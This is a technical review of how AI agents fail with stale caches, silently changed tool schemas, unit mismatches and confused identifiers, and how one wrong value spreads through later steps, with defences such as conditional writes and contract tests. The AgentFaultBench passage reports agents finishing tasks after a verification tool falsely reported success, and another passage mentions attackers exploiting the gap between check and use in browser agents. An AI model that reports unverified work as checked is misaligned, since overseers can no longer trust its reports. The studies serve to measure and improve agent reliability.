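When an agent gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether its data was old or its reasoning was bad. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) separates the two by simulating a company whose records keep changing. The company manages software licences and keeps its data in two databases, a web service and a set of contracts. A permanent ledger records every hire, price change and licence transfer, so the researchers can work out the correct answer to any question as of any date.

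The agent answers 180 questions from stored copies of this data. If an answer is wrong today but was right when the system last refreshed the data, it counts as a freshness error. If it was wrong at both times, it counts as a reasoning error.

The researchers tested the agent with one-day-old and 28-day-old caches, with scheduled refresh on and off. With the one-day-old cache, there were seven freshness errors whether refresh was on or off. The table shows the results for the 28-day-old cache.

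| Data | Refresh interval | Freshness errors, refresh on | Freshness errors, refresh off |
|---|---|---|---|
| User status | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| Licence assignments | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| Prices | 7 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 45 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that staleness depends on the refresh schedule, not on the cache's age, meaning the time since it was first built. An old cache can hold recent values if the system keeps replacing them. With refresh off, the values were as old as the cache, and errors rose from seven to 45.

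The rate of change matters too. The contract terms were 29 days old in both conditions but caused no errors, because the ledger contained only 27 renewals. Singh and colleagues attribute staleness to the rate of change multiplied by the refresh interval, the rT in the formula above.

They also found that an obvious monitoring measure, the number of times a query met an expired entry, was useless because it was zero in both conditions. The system replaced every entry before it expired when refresh was on, and never checked for expired entries when refresh was off. Recording when each value was last refreshed would have revealed the difference.

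The benchmark may undercount freshness errors. An answer that combines today's licence assignments with last week's prices may not match the correct answer for either date, and the benchmark then counts it as a reasoning error even though old data caused it. The gap between four and 45 is too large to be chance, but the experiment used one model and one simulated business, so the counts do not show how common stale answers are in real companies.

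### Searching an old index

A whole search index can be out of date, so that every search misses recent documents. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by limiting Google results to pages from before a chosen date. The agent had to fill in missing words in the abstracts of papers about scientific breakthroughs. The cut-off was three years before each paper's publication, at publication, or three years after.

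The quality of the restored text varied with the cut-off date, but less so for more capable models. Telling the agent to reason step by step about which date range to search helped GPT-4-turbo in most tests. With half the words missing from papers published in 2015, this instruction raised GPT-4-turbo's similarity score from 0.78 to 0.86 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.79 to 0.61.

These models are old and had probably seen many of the abstracts in training, so they may not have needed the search engine for famous papers. The experiment may therefore understate the harm an old index does when an agent needs information that wasn't in its training data. The agents seldom considered the date unprompted, and did so mainly when a search returned little of use. But an old index can also return plenty of relevant pages that are out of date.

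### When an agent reuses an earlier result

Even when a tool returns current data, an agent has to decide when to call it again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared these decisions with people's. It used 76 scenarios, ranging from airline baggage rules, which rarely change, through hotel availability to stock-market orders. For each scenario, the researchers wrote a few example conversations in which a tool had already returned the relevant information and the user then asked a further question. GPT-4o generated more from these examples, and the researchers removed the poor ones, leaving 1,864.

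Each conversation had three versions, which differed only in how long the user waited before the last question. For baggage rules, the wait was around three minutes, three days or three months. For stock orders, it was around three seconds, three minutes or three hours. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference and scored 18 models as follows:

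alignment = ½ × (share of "call again" cases in which the agent called + share of "answer directly" cases in which it did not)

An agent that guesses, or always does the same thing, scores 50 percent. Without timestamps on the messages, the models couldn't know how much time had passed, and the best one scored just over 55 percent. With timestamps, no model exceeded 65 percent. Most models called tools more often once they had timestamps, but in both kinds of case. They also made more calls in longer conversations, even when the wait was similar, so they may have judged age by the number of messages instead of by elapsed time.

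Stating the elapsed time ("2 minutes passed") raised scores by at most four points, so poor date arithmetic was not the main problem. The Qwen3 models rarely reasoned about time. Words such as "time", "date" or "hour" appeared in no more than 16 percent of their reasoning.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time did almost nothing. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but had little effect on most other models. Further training on people's preferences worked best, greatly improving five small open models, even on scenarios absent from the training data. Newer models may need less help. Nobody checked whether the value had really changed, so the scores measure how closely models matched people's caution, not whether they were right.

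An agent may have the newer information and still use the old. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which something a user said made an earlier memory obsolete without directly contradicting it. Models that recognised the memory as outdated did not always apply the update, and questions worded as if the old fact were still true easily misled them.

### Decisions overtaken by events

Suppose that at 13:05 a user asks an agent to find a restaurant for a walk-in dinner at 20:30, and the agent picks the best one nearby. At 18:40, the electricity company announces emergency substation work that will cut power to the restaurant's district from 19:50. The agent's information was correct and current when it chose the restaurant, but the choice is now wrong.

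This example comes from Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*. They show that fresh data can offer only limited protection against such changes. If a fact changes at random at rate r, then

P(fact still holds at the time of action) = e^(−r × age of the data at the decision) × e^(−r × delay before the action)

Perfectly fresh data raises the first factor to 1 but doesn't change the second. If a fact changes once a day on average, the delay of seven hours and 25 minutes before dinner still limits the probability to 73 percent. Only information that arrives after the decision can raise it further.

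It is hard to match news to the decisions it affects. The electricity company's notice, for example, does not mention the restaurant. Merimi and colleagues had a model write "watch conditions" for each decision, a short list of events that would spoil the plan, with the names of everything the plan depended on. Software then compared each new notice with these lists and passed on the closest matches. The researchers tested this on 128 fictional decisions, half of which needed to change.

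| Notices passed to the agent | Decisive notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct | Qwen3-235B correct | Ministral 8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Matches for the decision's own text | 62% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Matches for the text and watch conditions | 92% | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| All | 100% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

The first row follows from the test's design, since an agent that receives no news keeps every choice. Once a decisive notice arrived, all three models changed the decision at least 90 percent of the time. The weaker models did badly because they also abandoned good decisions. When the agents received only related notices that should not have changed the decision, Claude kept every decision, Qwen3-235B kept 41 percent and Ministral 8B kept 19 percent. Many of these notices described a disruption that would end before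 the activity or start after it.

Real news would be harder to match and to trust than the fictional notices, which were short and always true. The method also requires the agent to know, when it decides, that the restaurant's power comes from that substation.

Data can also change during a very short delay between reading and acting. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies an older term from computer security, "time-of-check to time-of-use", to agents that check something in one step and rely on it in the next. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how this happens in a web browser, where the page can change while the model decides what to do. The agent may then click on a page that no longer matches the one it read. Both papers are mainly about attackers, but an ordinary update to the page can have the same effect.

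### Expiry times matched to the data

Most caches limit staleness by giving each value an expiry time. *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* (Mao, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) explains that requests to the source grow in inverse proportion to this interval. By the formula above, a value that changes once a day needs a refresh every 29 minutes, or about 50 a day, to keep stale reads to 1 percent. A value that changes once a year needs only a weekly refresh. Singh and colleagues therefore advise basing intervals on measured rates of change instead of on how important the data seems.

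When a cache can make only a limited number of requests, refreshing every item equally often can leave less data stale than refreshing each item in proportion to how often it changes. Suppose one price changes ten times a day and another once, and the cache can make 11 requests a day. If it makes ten requests for the fast-changing price and one for the slow one, both are stale in 36.8 percent of reads. If it divides the requests equally, the fast-changing price is stale in 53.9 percent of reads and the slow one in 8.6 percent, for a lower average of 31.2 percent. The average falls because extra requests for the fast-changing price keep it current only briefly. This average counts both prices equally, and an agent that mostly needs the fast-changing one should probably fetch it live.

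A source can instead notify the cache whenever a value changes. In an example by Mao and colleagues where 90% of requests are reads, this adds about a fifth as much overhead as very short expiry times, if a notification and an extra fetch add the same overhead. But the source has to track what the cache holds, and an agent developer who caches another company's data usually can't arrange that.

### Reading again before acting

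Before an irreversible action, the agent can read the value again, but this requires an extra call and may distract the agent. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, tested re-reading on simulated household tasks with Qwen3-14B. They ran each task twice from the same point, once with an extra look at the surroundings and once without.

Looking again straight after a correct observation reduced success by 6.45 percentage points in 93 tasks that the agent normally completed. Success on these tasks could only fall, so the figure exaggerates the harm. When tasks the agent normally failed were included, success fell by 3.77 points in one set and did not change in another, and either result could be due to chance. In 106 tasks where the observation was two actions out of date, looking again turned 17 failures into successes and ten successes into failures.

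The new information does not explain most of the benefit. In a further test, looking again rescued ten tasks, and eight of those also succeeded when the agent made the same query but never saw the result. Xiao and colleagues got better results with a small program that predicted when re-reading would help. It raised the success rate from 70.3 to 73.3 percent over 300 runs and never intervened when the observation was correct. The risk of distraction may be smaller when an agent checks an account balance before a transfer, because that is simpler than looking around a simulated house.

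Re-reading also leaves a short gap before the action, when the data can still change. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this gap with 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. When a change was forced into the gap between check and write, 45.5 percent of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2 percent of writes were unsafe. For most purposes a last-moment check removes nearly all the risk, but a busy system that performs millions of writes would still make some unsafe ones.

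### Writes that check for changes

A conditional write closes the gap by making the check part of the write itself. Suppose an agent reads version 17 of a data snapshot, sees that it has passed validation, and decides to publish it. It can send this command:

```
UPDATE snapshots SET published = true
WHERE id = 7 AND version = 17
```

If anyone has changed the record since, its version is no longer 17, so the command does nothing. Many services offer an equivalent, such as the `If-Match` header on the web and `resourceVersion` in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines.

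The drawback is that a version number changes for harmless reasons too. Someone may have added an audit note to the snapshot. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, version checks prevented every unsafe write in the planned scenarios but also blocked 80 percent of the harmless changes. The alternative is to check the facts that matter:

```
UPDATE snapshots SET published = true
WHERE id = 7 AND validation = 'PASSED' AND published = false
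```

This form was just as safe in those scenarios and blocked no harmless changes, so the share of operations completed safely rose from 38.1 to 74.4 percent. But it protects only against problems that the developer has thought of. In a test with five dangers that the conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, it missed all five, while the version check caught three. Both checks missed dangers recorded in a different table, for example when another job had started to use a file that the agent was about to delete. To prevent that error, both programs had to lock the file's record before they checked or changed anything.

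The harness should supply the version number, because models sometimes copy it wrongly. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a wrong version in 43.7 percent of its requests. Occasionally the wrong number matched the record's new version, and the write went through. Across three small models, 4.9 percent of decisions led to an unsafe write when the model supplied the version, and none did when the harness supplied it.

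A blocked agent also needs to understand why the write failed. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that the version had changed and let them read a possibly outdated copy, the agents retried the unsafe write 48.2 percent of the time. When the message named the failed condition and gave the current value, they retried 1.6 percent of the time. The checks took less than a millisecond, so the main loss from a block is the model's wasted work. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), which covers systems with several agents, therefore recommends locking a record in advance when wasting a model run is worse than making other agents wait.

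None of this helps unless the service supports conditional writes or locks, and a browser agent buying a ticket through an ordinary web page has neither. According to *Atomicity for Agents*, the agent can only check the page for relevant changes immediately before it clicks. This leaves less time for the data to change between the check and the click, but it can still happen.

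## Changed fields, mismatched units and confused identifiers

An agent can misread a tool's output even when the value is accurate, current and complete. If a shop's database stores prices in cents, the payload `{"price": 1999}` is correct, but an agent that assumes dollars will quote $1,999 for a $19.99 item. The payload doesn't show the unit. An agent may also read a field correctly for months, then misread it after the service changes what the field means.

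### Why format checks pass

A schema for the shop's response might require a `price` field containing a number of at least zero. The value 1999 passes this check whether it is in cents or dollars, because the schema does not specify a unit.

Times have the same problem. `2026-11-02T09:00:00` has no time zone, so if the service uses New York time and the agent assumes UTC, the agent will be five hours early. A strict validator can reject times without a time zone, but it will still accept local times that the service has wrongly labelled with `Z`, which means UTC.

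A field can also keep its name while its definition changes. Suppose `active_customers` counts everyone who bought something in the past year, and the company shortens the period to 90 days. The field still holds a whole number, but a smaller one, and an agent may mistake the drop for customers leaving. Sometimes a field's meaning depends on a second field. *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023), an interview study of 17 software developers, gives the example of an account balance with a tax flag. The flag could mean that the balance already includes tax or that it is tax-deductible.

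New category codes cause errors when an agent works by exclusion. If code 3 means "returned", an agent might count every other order as a sale. When the shop adds code 4 for fraudulent orders, the agent counts those as sales too. A schema that lists the allowed codes usually wouldn't catch this, because the shop would normally add code 4 to the list at the same time.

A default value can hide missing data. A weather service that has no reading might return 0, which is an ordinary winter temperature in Celsius. A schema that requires a number may contribute to this, because it rejects `null`, which would show that the reading is missing.

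Column order matters when a tool returns rows without column names. In `["Leeds", 412, 388]`, the numbers might be arrivals and departures. If an update swaps the two columns, both still contain whole numbers of about the right size.

### The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, because one program wrote numbers in a unit that the next program did not expect. The orbiter cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains the error.

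The orbiter used spinning wheels to control its orientation. Sunlight pushed unevenly on its single solar panel, so the wheels gradually built up momentum, which the orbiter removed by firing small thrusters. Each firing also changed the orbiter's path slightly. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

The specification for this file required newton seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a firing of 44.5 newton seconds appeared in the file as 10. The navigation software read this as 10 newton seconds and underestimated the firing's effect by a factor of 4.45. Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, and the errors added up over the nine-month flight.

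Formatting errors, a more obvious fault, delayed the discovery. For the first four months the navigators could not use the file, so they made their own estimates from emails about each firing. Engineers had fixed the format by April 1999, and within a week of using the corrected files, the navigators could see that the data underestimated the effect of the firings.

The navigators could not easily find out why, because they measured the orbiter's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only movement towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was sideways. The orbiter's own software did the same calculation in the correct unit and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of these data until long after launch. NASA concluded that comparing them with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error. When the navigators found conflicts,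 they discussed them by email instead of filing formal reports, and nobody made sure they were resolved.

The last warnings were drops in the estimated height of the orbiter's closest pass over Mars. The final course correction, on 15 September, aimed for 226 kilometres. Over the next week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival to as little as 110. The orbiter could survive a pass at 80 kilometres. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path but had not prepared for one and did not carry it out. Later calculations with the correct unit gave a height of 57 kilometres.

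The written specification was correct. The investigators found that the developers had not used it properly in testing, and found no evidence that anyone had tested the ground software end to end.

### How services change under their clients

The orbiter's file had the wrong unit from the start. In other cases, a client reads a service's output correctly until the service changes.

*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies of software changes that make existing client programs fail. In one study of npm, a large collection of JavaScript packages, 1,034 of 1,519 such changes (68.1 percent) were behavioural, meaning the interface stayed the same but the software did something different. According to *Who Broke Me?* (2026), a study of how to repair these failures, the npm figure covers changes that package maintainers had marked as breaking.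 It therefore leaves out changes the maintainers did not recognise as breaking, which are probably the hardest for clients to notice.

Some behavioural changes cause errors. Of 296 such changes in Java libraries, 162 changed a returned value and 105 changed when a function raises an error or which error it raises.

A changed default can give a client a different result for the same request. When the machine-learning library Scikit-Learn changed one default setting of a classifier, accuracy in one example rose from 0.05 to 0.82. Someone comparing results from before and after the update could easily credit the improvement to the wrong cause. *Who Broke Me?* cites a finding that changed defaults in this library affected 35 percent of the client programs examined.

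The review's largest count for web services covers 3,075 of them. The most common breaking change was a change to a returned field's data type, which occurred 23,048 times across 714 services. A type check could catch these changes. The count can't show how often a field's meaning changes while its type stays the same, because published specifications mostly describe structure.

Developers' habits suggest that such changes are not rare. All 17 developers interviewed for *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* considered deletions and renames to be breaking changes, but only five said the same of behavioural changes, such as a new time zone for a timestamp. Some deliberately changed behaviour to avoid changing the structure. This keeps client programs running, but a fault that would have caused an error now goes unreported. One developer said that customers notice when values differ from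 last time and contact support, but an agent that starts each conversation afresh has no previous value to compare.

Tools made for agents also change often. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) compared successive versions of 39 tool packages that use the Model Context Protocol, 604 releases in all. In 1,197 cases a tool's request schema had changed, and in 580 of these every old request remained valid. They were studying whether updates give agents new powers without the user's approval, so they did not examine what the tools returned. There is little evidence on how agents cope with such changes, partly because most benchmarks keep their tools and schemas fixed (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *The World Won't Stay Still*).

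### Renames that cause errors and changes that do not

When a service renames a tool or parameter, an agent that uses the old name usually gets an error. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated household in which the tool `Go` becomes `NavigateTo`. A call in the old form returns "Invalid tool format", so the agent can at least detect the problem and try something else. Agents in Kraishan's trials detected most errors of this kind.

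Software can often repair these calls. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed parameters, left outdated examples in tool descriptions and added similar-looking tools. On tasks that Qwen3.5-9B had previously got right, these changes caused 22 failures in one benchmark and 45 in another. A validator could detect 20 of the 22 and all 45, because the calls were invalid or incomplete. When the researchers returned the validation errors to the model, it corrected 19 of the 22 failures and 33 of the 45. In the benchmark where they tested each change separately, the extra tools caused most of the failures. The researchers designed every change to preserve the tools' meaning, so the high detection rate does not apply to silent changes.

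*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injects "schema drift" caused by mismatched API versions, along with timeouts, rate limits, partial responses and stale data. At the medium setting, faults affected 17.5 percent of tool calls and schema drift made up 15 percent of the faults, so it affected fewer than 3 percent of calls. Success fell by 7.5 percent for a simple agent and by 10 percent for one that reflected on its mistakes. Gupta reports that errors from schema drift carried over into later calls, but did not test schema drift separately, so how much of the drop it caused is unknown. Both models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old.

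A rename causes an error only if the service rejects names it does not recognise. ChEMBL, the drug database that ignored a misnamed filter, would probably ignore an outdated filter name too. Other changes leave the old request valid but alter its result. *AgentPerturb* (2026), a test of agents under altered conditions, includes a change in how a tool numbers items. If the tool used to count from zero and now counts from one, a request for item 3 still succeeds but returns the item before the one the agent wanted.

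*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines what passes a check after changes like these. The researchers had models repair programs after updates to Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. One update made a program print `3` instead of `Priority.HIGH`. Another made a sum slightly more accurate, so it no longer matched totals already stored in a ledger. In an earlier study, the same team wrote a set of possible repairs, and 80 percent of the wrong ones passed a check that the program ran normally and its output had the right shape and types. The figure may differ for real programs, because the repairs were the team's own and the study included updates that cause errors as well as silent ones.

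### Document numbers that were also scan numbers

Identifiers are especially easy to confuse because most carry no meaning. The historical archive that Jeffries studied uses plain integers to number its documents and, separately, its page scans. All but two of its 17,807 document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. An agent that passed a document number to the scan service would therefore almost always get a success status and the wrong scan. In one incident in the live system, an agent cited a document number as a scan number, which produced a valid-looking reference to the wrong item.

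Jeffries tested whether a label would prevent this. The user asked for a scan number, but the tool's output contained only a document number and a link, so the agent should have said that the output gave no scan number. The document number appeared as `Document [1064]` without the label and `Document [doc:1064]` with it. Agents gave an unsupported answer in all 120 runs without the label and in 113 of 120 (94 percent) with it. Most of the wrong answers presented the document number as a scan number, and some used part of the link.

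Other models that checked the answers did little better, accepting a false answer in 18 of 30 cases without the label and 14 of 30 with it. For the archive's other faults, such as missing totals, clearer wording had reduced the number they accepted from 30 of 30 to zero.

The label was a much weaker hint than the wording used for those other faults. The prefix `doc:` did not include the missing fact or any instruction about what not to claim, and the user's question implied that a scan number was available. A sentence such as "this output contains no scan number" might have worked better, but Jeffries did not try one.

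Similar confusion can occur whenever an agent moves between systems. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), on agents that query company databases, notes that different sources may use different identifiers for the same customer. A query with the wrong identifier can be valid but return an empty or incorrect result. The paper recommends translating identifiers with a software registry instead of instructions in the prompt. A registry won't help if the request is ambiguous. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) finds that agents choose the right tool but the wrong person or document when several share a name, and recommends asking the user which one they mean.

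### Which defences work

The easiest defence is to put the unit in the field's name. An agent is less likely to misread `price_cents` than `price`, and a developer who switches to dollars has to rename the field, which makes the change visible. But the identifier experiment shows that agents may not use the label. *TrustDABench* (2026) includes a test of this for units, which converts a column, for example from kilograms to grams, updates the header and repeats the original question.

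A typed quantity stores the unit with the number, as in `{"value": 10, "unit": "lbf·s"}`, so that software can convert it or refuse to combine it with an incompatible one. The software has to check the unit as well as the kind of quantity, since pound-force seconds and newton seconds both measure impulse. The unit also has to be correct at the source. If the orbiter's program had labelled its output "newton seconds", as the specification required, the label would have made the wrong numbers look more trustworthy. Typed quantities protect a calculation only if software does it, because a model that reads the payload as text can ignore the unit.

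Version pinning keeps a client on a version that the client's developer has tested. Thirteen of the 17 developers in the interview study offer several versions of a service at once. But developers create a new version only for changes they consider breaking, and most do not consider behavioural changes breaking, so a timestamp's time zone could change within a pinned version. A pinned tool package may also call a remote service that has changed.

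Pinning can also burden users. In the releases that Ameur and colleagues examined, asking users to approve every change to a request schema would have required 1,197 approvals, or 2,004 if changes to tool descriptions were included. Asking only when an update might let the agent do something new would have required 645. None of these rules can detect a tool whose behavior changes while its schema stays the same.

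Contract tests can detect such a change if they check the content of a response as well as its format. For example, a test might request an old invoice for $19.99 and require the amount in cents, 1999. The test would fail if the service switched to dollars. How many errors tests catch depends on their inputs. For silent changes, Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that tests on typical inputs passed 57.1 percent of the possible wrong repairs. Adding one input based on the release note reduced this to 8.0 percent.

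The extra input helped less with GPT-5.6-luna, a stronger model that wrote whole programs. The share of wrong programs that passed fell from 71.3 to 48.1 percent for GPT-5.6-luna, compared with a fall from 51.7 to 11.4 percent for gpt-oss-20b. The GPT-5.6-luna figures are imprecise because the model wrote only 23 wrong programs that ran normally.

This method works only if a release note mentions the change. If none does, a developer can record what a library returns before an update and compare it with the results afterward, as *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) proposes. For a tool with live data, the developer has to compare records that should not change, such as last year's invoices. Developers may ignore tests that raise too many alerts, so *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) recommends flagging a change only if it breaks something the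 agent relies on.

Jeffries concludes that labels are not enough to keep identifiers distinct and that software has to enforce the difference. The archive could use `doc_1064` and `scan_1064` and have each tool reject the other's prefix. This would turn a silent fault into a signalled one, as checkable schema rules did in Li and colleagues' tests. The prefixes alone would not be enough. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks with many tools, describes an agent that received `acct_tok_5212` in a field for account numbers and gave it as its final answer. Validating tool calls would not catch that mistake either, because the agent never passed the identifier to another tool.

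## How one wrong value spreads through later steps

An agent that accepts a wrong value usually uses it later. The value stays in the conversation, where the agent can pass it to another tool, base a decision on it or save it in a record. Each of these steps can work correctly and still spread the error.

### One wrong order status in five steps

Suppose a customer asks an agent to send order 7315 to a new address. The order is still in the warehouse, with the status "pending".

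1. The agent looks up the order. Because of an indexing error, the tool returns the status of the customer's previous order, `{"order": 7315, "status": "delivered"}`, and the harness adds this to the conversation.
2. The agent asks a second tool what the shop can do with a "delivered" order. The tool correctly answers that the shop can replace or refund it but can't change its address.
3. The agent drops the address change and decides to send a replacement.
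4. It orders the replacement and adds a note to the customer's record: "Order 7315 delivered to old address. Replacement sent."
5. Before it finishes, the agent reads the record to check its work. The note agrees with what it remembers, so it tells the customer that the first parcel went to the old address.

Only the first response was wrong. The check in step 5 confirms that the agent saved the note, but it can't confirm the delivery, because the note came from the same faulty lookup. To anyone who opens the record next week, the note will look like independent evidence of the delivery. The warehouse, meanwhile, sends the original parcel to the old address.

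The agent could have discovered the error if the customer had objected that nothing had arrived, or if the replacement tool had independently checked the order's status. But a customer who has just moved could easily assume that the parcel had gone to the old flat.

### A simple survival model

Suppose an agent misses a fault at first with probability m, and each of k later steps exposes it with probability c. If the steps are independent, the fault survives them all with probability

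P(fault survives) = m(1 − c)^k

With m = 0.41, c = 0.1 and k = 5, this gives 0.41 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.24, so about one fault in four would reach the end of the task. Here m is roughly the share of plausible wrong values that agents in Kraishan's trials did not treat as a problem, and c and k are only illustrative.

The formula underestimates how many faults survive a long task, partly because it gives every fault the same chance of exposure at each step. Under that assumption, only 5 percent of faults survive 20 steps. Suppose instead that half of them have a 0.2 chance of exposure at each step and the other half have none, because nothing the agent will read contradicts them. The average chance is still 0.1, but 27 percent of faults now survive five steps and 21 percent survive 20.

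The steps also stop being independent once the wrong value is in the context. In the order example, the agent asked about delivered orders and received an answer that fitted its mistake. If the chance of exposure starts at 0.1 and halves with each step, 82 percent of faults survive five steps. Occasionally, contamination makes exposure more likely because the error grows until the result is plainly impossible. The thruster errors on the Mars Climate Orbiter accumulated like this, although the team did not act in time. The formula also treats exposure as the end of the fault, but agents often keep using values they have questioned.

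### Wrong values as arguments

*PlanBench-XL* provides figures for the second step, in which a wrong value becomes part of a later request. Each of its 327 retail tasks needs at least five tool calls, and the agent must use the results of some calls as inputs to others. The agent finds its tools by searching a collection of 1,665.

The researchers created failures by replacing some useful tools in the search results with near-copies, always leaving at least one way to reach the answer. One kind of copy returned an explicit error, such as "endpoint unavailable". Another returned an impossible or false value without an error, such as `refund_status=tuna`. A third kind had a description that made clear it did a different job, and agents rarely used it.

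When a copy of a tool silently returned a wrong value, the four models in this analysis tried to use that value in a later call 42.2 percent of the time. The rate was 55.9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 75.5 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. No model passed on an error message as if it were data. When the researchers tested one kind of failure at a time, silent failures reduced accuracy the most for all four models.

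These rates measure attempts, because the test environment rejected any call that contained an untrusted value. A real service might have accepted many of these calls. The rates could be higher for realistic faults, since some injected values were absurd enough for a careful reader to reject.

Agents seldom recovered from a wrong step, even in ordinary runs without the substituted tools. In 72.4 percent of GPT-5.4's failures in those runs, the agent made some progress, then took an unhelpful step and never made progress again. Across the models, for 78.0 percent of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agent's earlier search results had included at least one tool that would have helped.

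In 80.6 percent of its failed runs with the substituted tools, GPT-5.4 reported that it could not find the answer, which a user can at least respond to. Llama-3.3-70B gave an unsupported value in 71.7 percent of its failed runs with those tools.

### Wrong values and the choice of action

A wrong value can also change the plan without appearing in any later request. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, measured this by altering the result of one order lookup in simulated customer-service tasks. They compared four versions of each task where possible:

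- The lookup returned the correct record.
- The lookup returned only an error message.
- The record was correct except for its order status, which the researchers changed to another of the seven valid statuses.
- The record was correct except for its payment identifier, which they replaced with a well-formed one that did not belong to the customer.

They then calculated how likely Qwen3-8B, a small model, was to choose each of 17 next actions (16 tools and a reply to the user). The table compares the three altered versions with the correct one. The last column excludes tasks in which one action was already almost certain.

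| Lookup result | Tasks | Tasks where re-reading became more likely, minus those where it became less likely | Most likely next action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 | 32 | 15 of 22 |
| False order status | 46 | 3 | 6 of 20 |
| False payment identifier | 37 | 13 | 0 of 16 |

An error message usually made the model more likely to read the data again, while a false status did not consistently do so. The difference was clearer when the researchers included later decisions. The error message changed the model's most likely action 28 times, 16 of them to a tool that re-reads data. The false status changed it 15 times, never to such a tool and nine times to one that alters data. The agent in the order example made the same kind of mistake when it ordered a replacement instead of checking the status.

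The false status still had an effect two calls later, although every other result was true. At that point it had moved the most likely action away from the benchmark's intended action in ten tasks and towards it in one.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model's own predictions showed that something was wrong. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so its surprise at a result x containing n tokens is

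S(x | context) = −(1/n) log P(x | context)

They calculated this once with only the tool's schema as context and once with the conversation as well. The difference,

G = S(x | schema and conversation) − S(x | schema),

is normally negative, because the conversation helps the model predict a correct result. If a result contradicts the conversation, G should rise.

The false payment identifier raised G in 30 of the 31 tasks where the correct identifier already appeared in the conversation, and in none of the six where it did not. The false status raised G in 26 of 46 tasks. To recognise a false status, the model often had to compare it with the customer's description or the shop's rules, whereas the false identifier conflicted with text the model had already seen.

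The result after the altered one was always true, so it could also have exposed the error. G rose for this result in 22 of 45 tasks after a false status and in 18 of 37 after a false identifier, about as often as expected by chance. After an error message, it rose in all 51. This suggests that true results following a false value were not generally unexpected to the model, which is a reason to expect a low c in the survival model.

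These experiments replayed a fixed sequence of actions, so they show what the model was inclined to do but not whether it would have completed the task. The counts are small, and eight of the nine changes towards actions that alter data involved the same tool.

### False confirmations

A final check can stop an error from spreading, but only if it runs. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested this in a working installation of GitLab, a software project management platform. (This is not the Gupta of *ReliabilityBench*.) Agents had to create an issue, write a report and verify both. In one condition, the verification tool reported success without running the check.

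GPT-4o mini produced the correct issue and report in all 24 of these runs, but met the full requirements, including a genuine check, in only one. In another version, software could detect that the check had not run, stop the agent from finishing, and give it another turn. The model then met the requirements in 23 of 24 runs, although the message it received did not name the problem. The false confirmation did no harm here because the work was correct, but the same agent would probably have missed an error.

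More detailed advice did not reliably improve on this simple message. In Gupta's main comparison, which also included several signalled faults, advice lowered the success rate of GPT-4o mini, an old model, by 8.3 percentage points and made no clear difference for two other old models.

### From the first call to the final answer

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran the same tasks with and without an error in the first tool call to estimate how often one early error makes the final answer wrong, which the studies of arguments and actions do not show. The tasks used simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops.

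The software changed one argument in the agent's first call before running it. A request for London's weather might become a request for Manchester's, or a date might move by 180 days. The tool then returned an accurate result for the altered request. The agent could not prevent the change, but it could notice that the result did not match its request and call the tool again. A service that misreads a filter creates much the same situation.

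Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. The starting rate was high partly because the prompt did not describe the tools' parameters and the harness let models write an answer before their call had run. In the 376 pairs where the run with the altered argument made at least one call and had no calls rejected for invalid arguments, the error rate rose from 26.3 to 71.0 percent.

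Of the 516 tasks the agents answered correctly without the altered argument, they got 286 wrong with it. In 157 of those 286 failures, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. Other runs ended in an incomplete task, a refusal or an invented result.

Some apparent robustness came from not using tools. About 95 percent of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers were wrong with or without the altered argument. It ran no tool in 165 of the 175 runs meant to include the alteration, so those runs had no call to alter.

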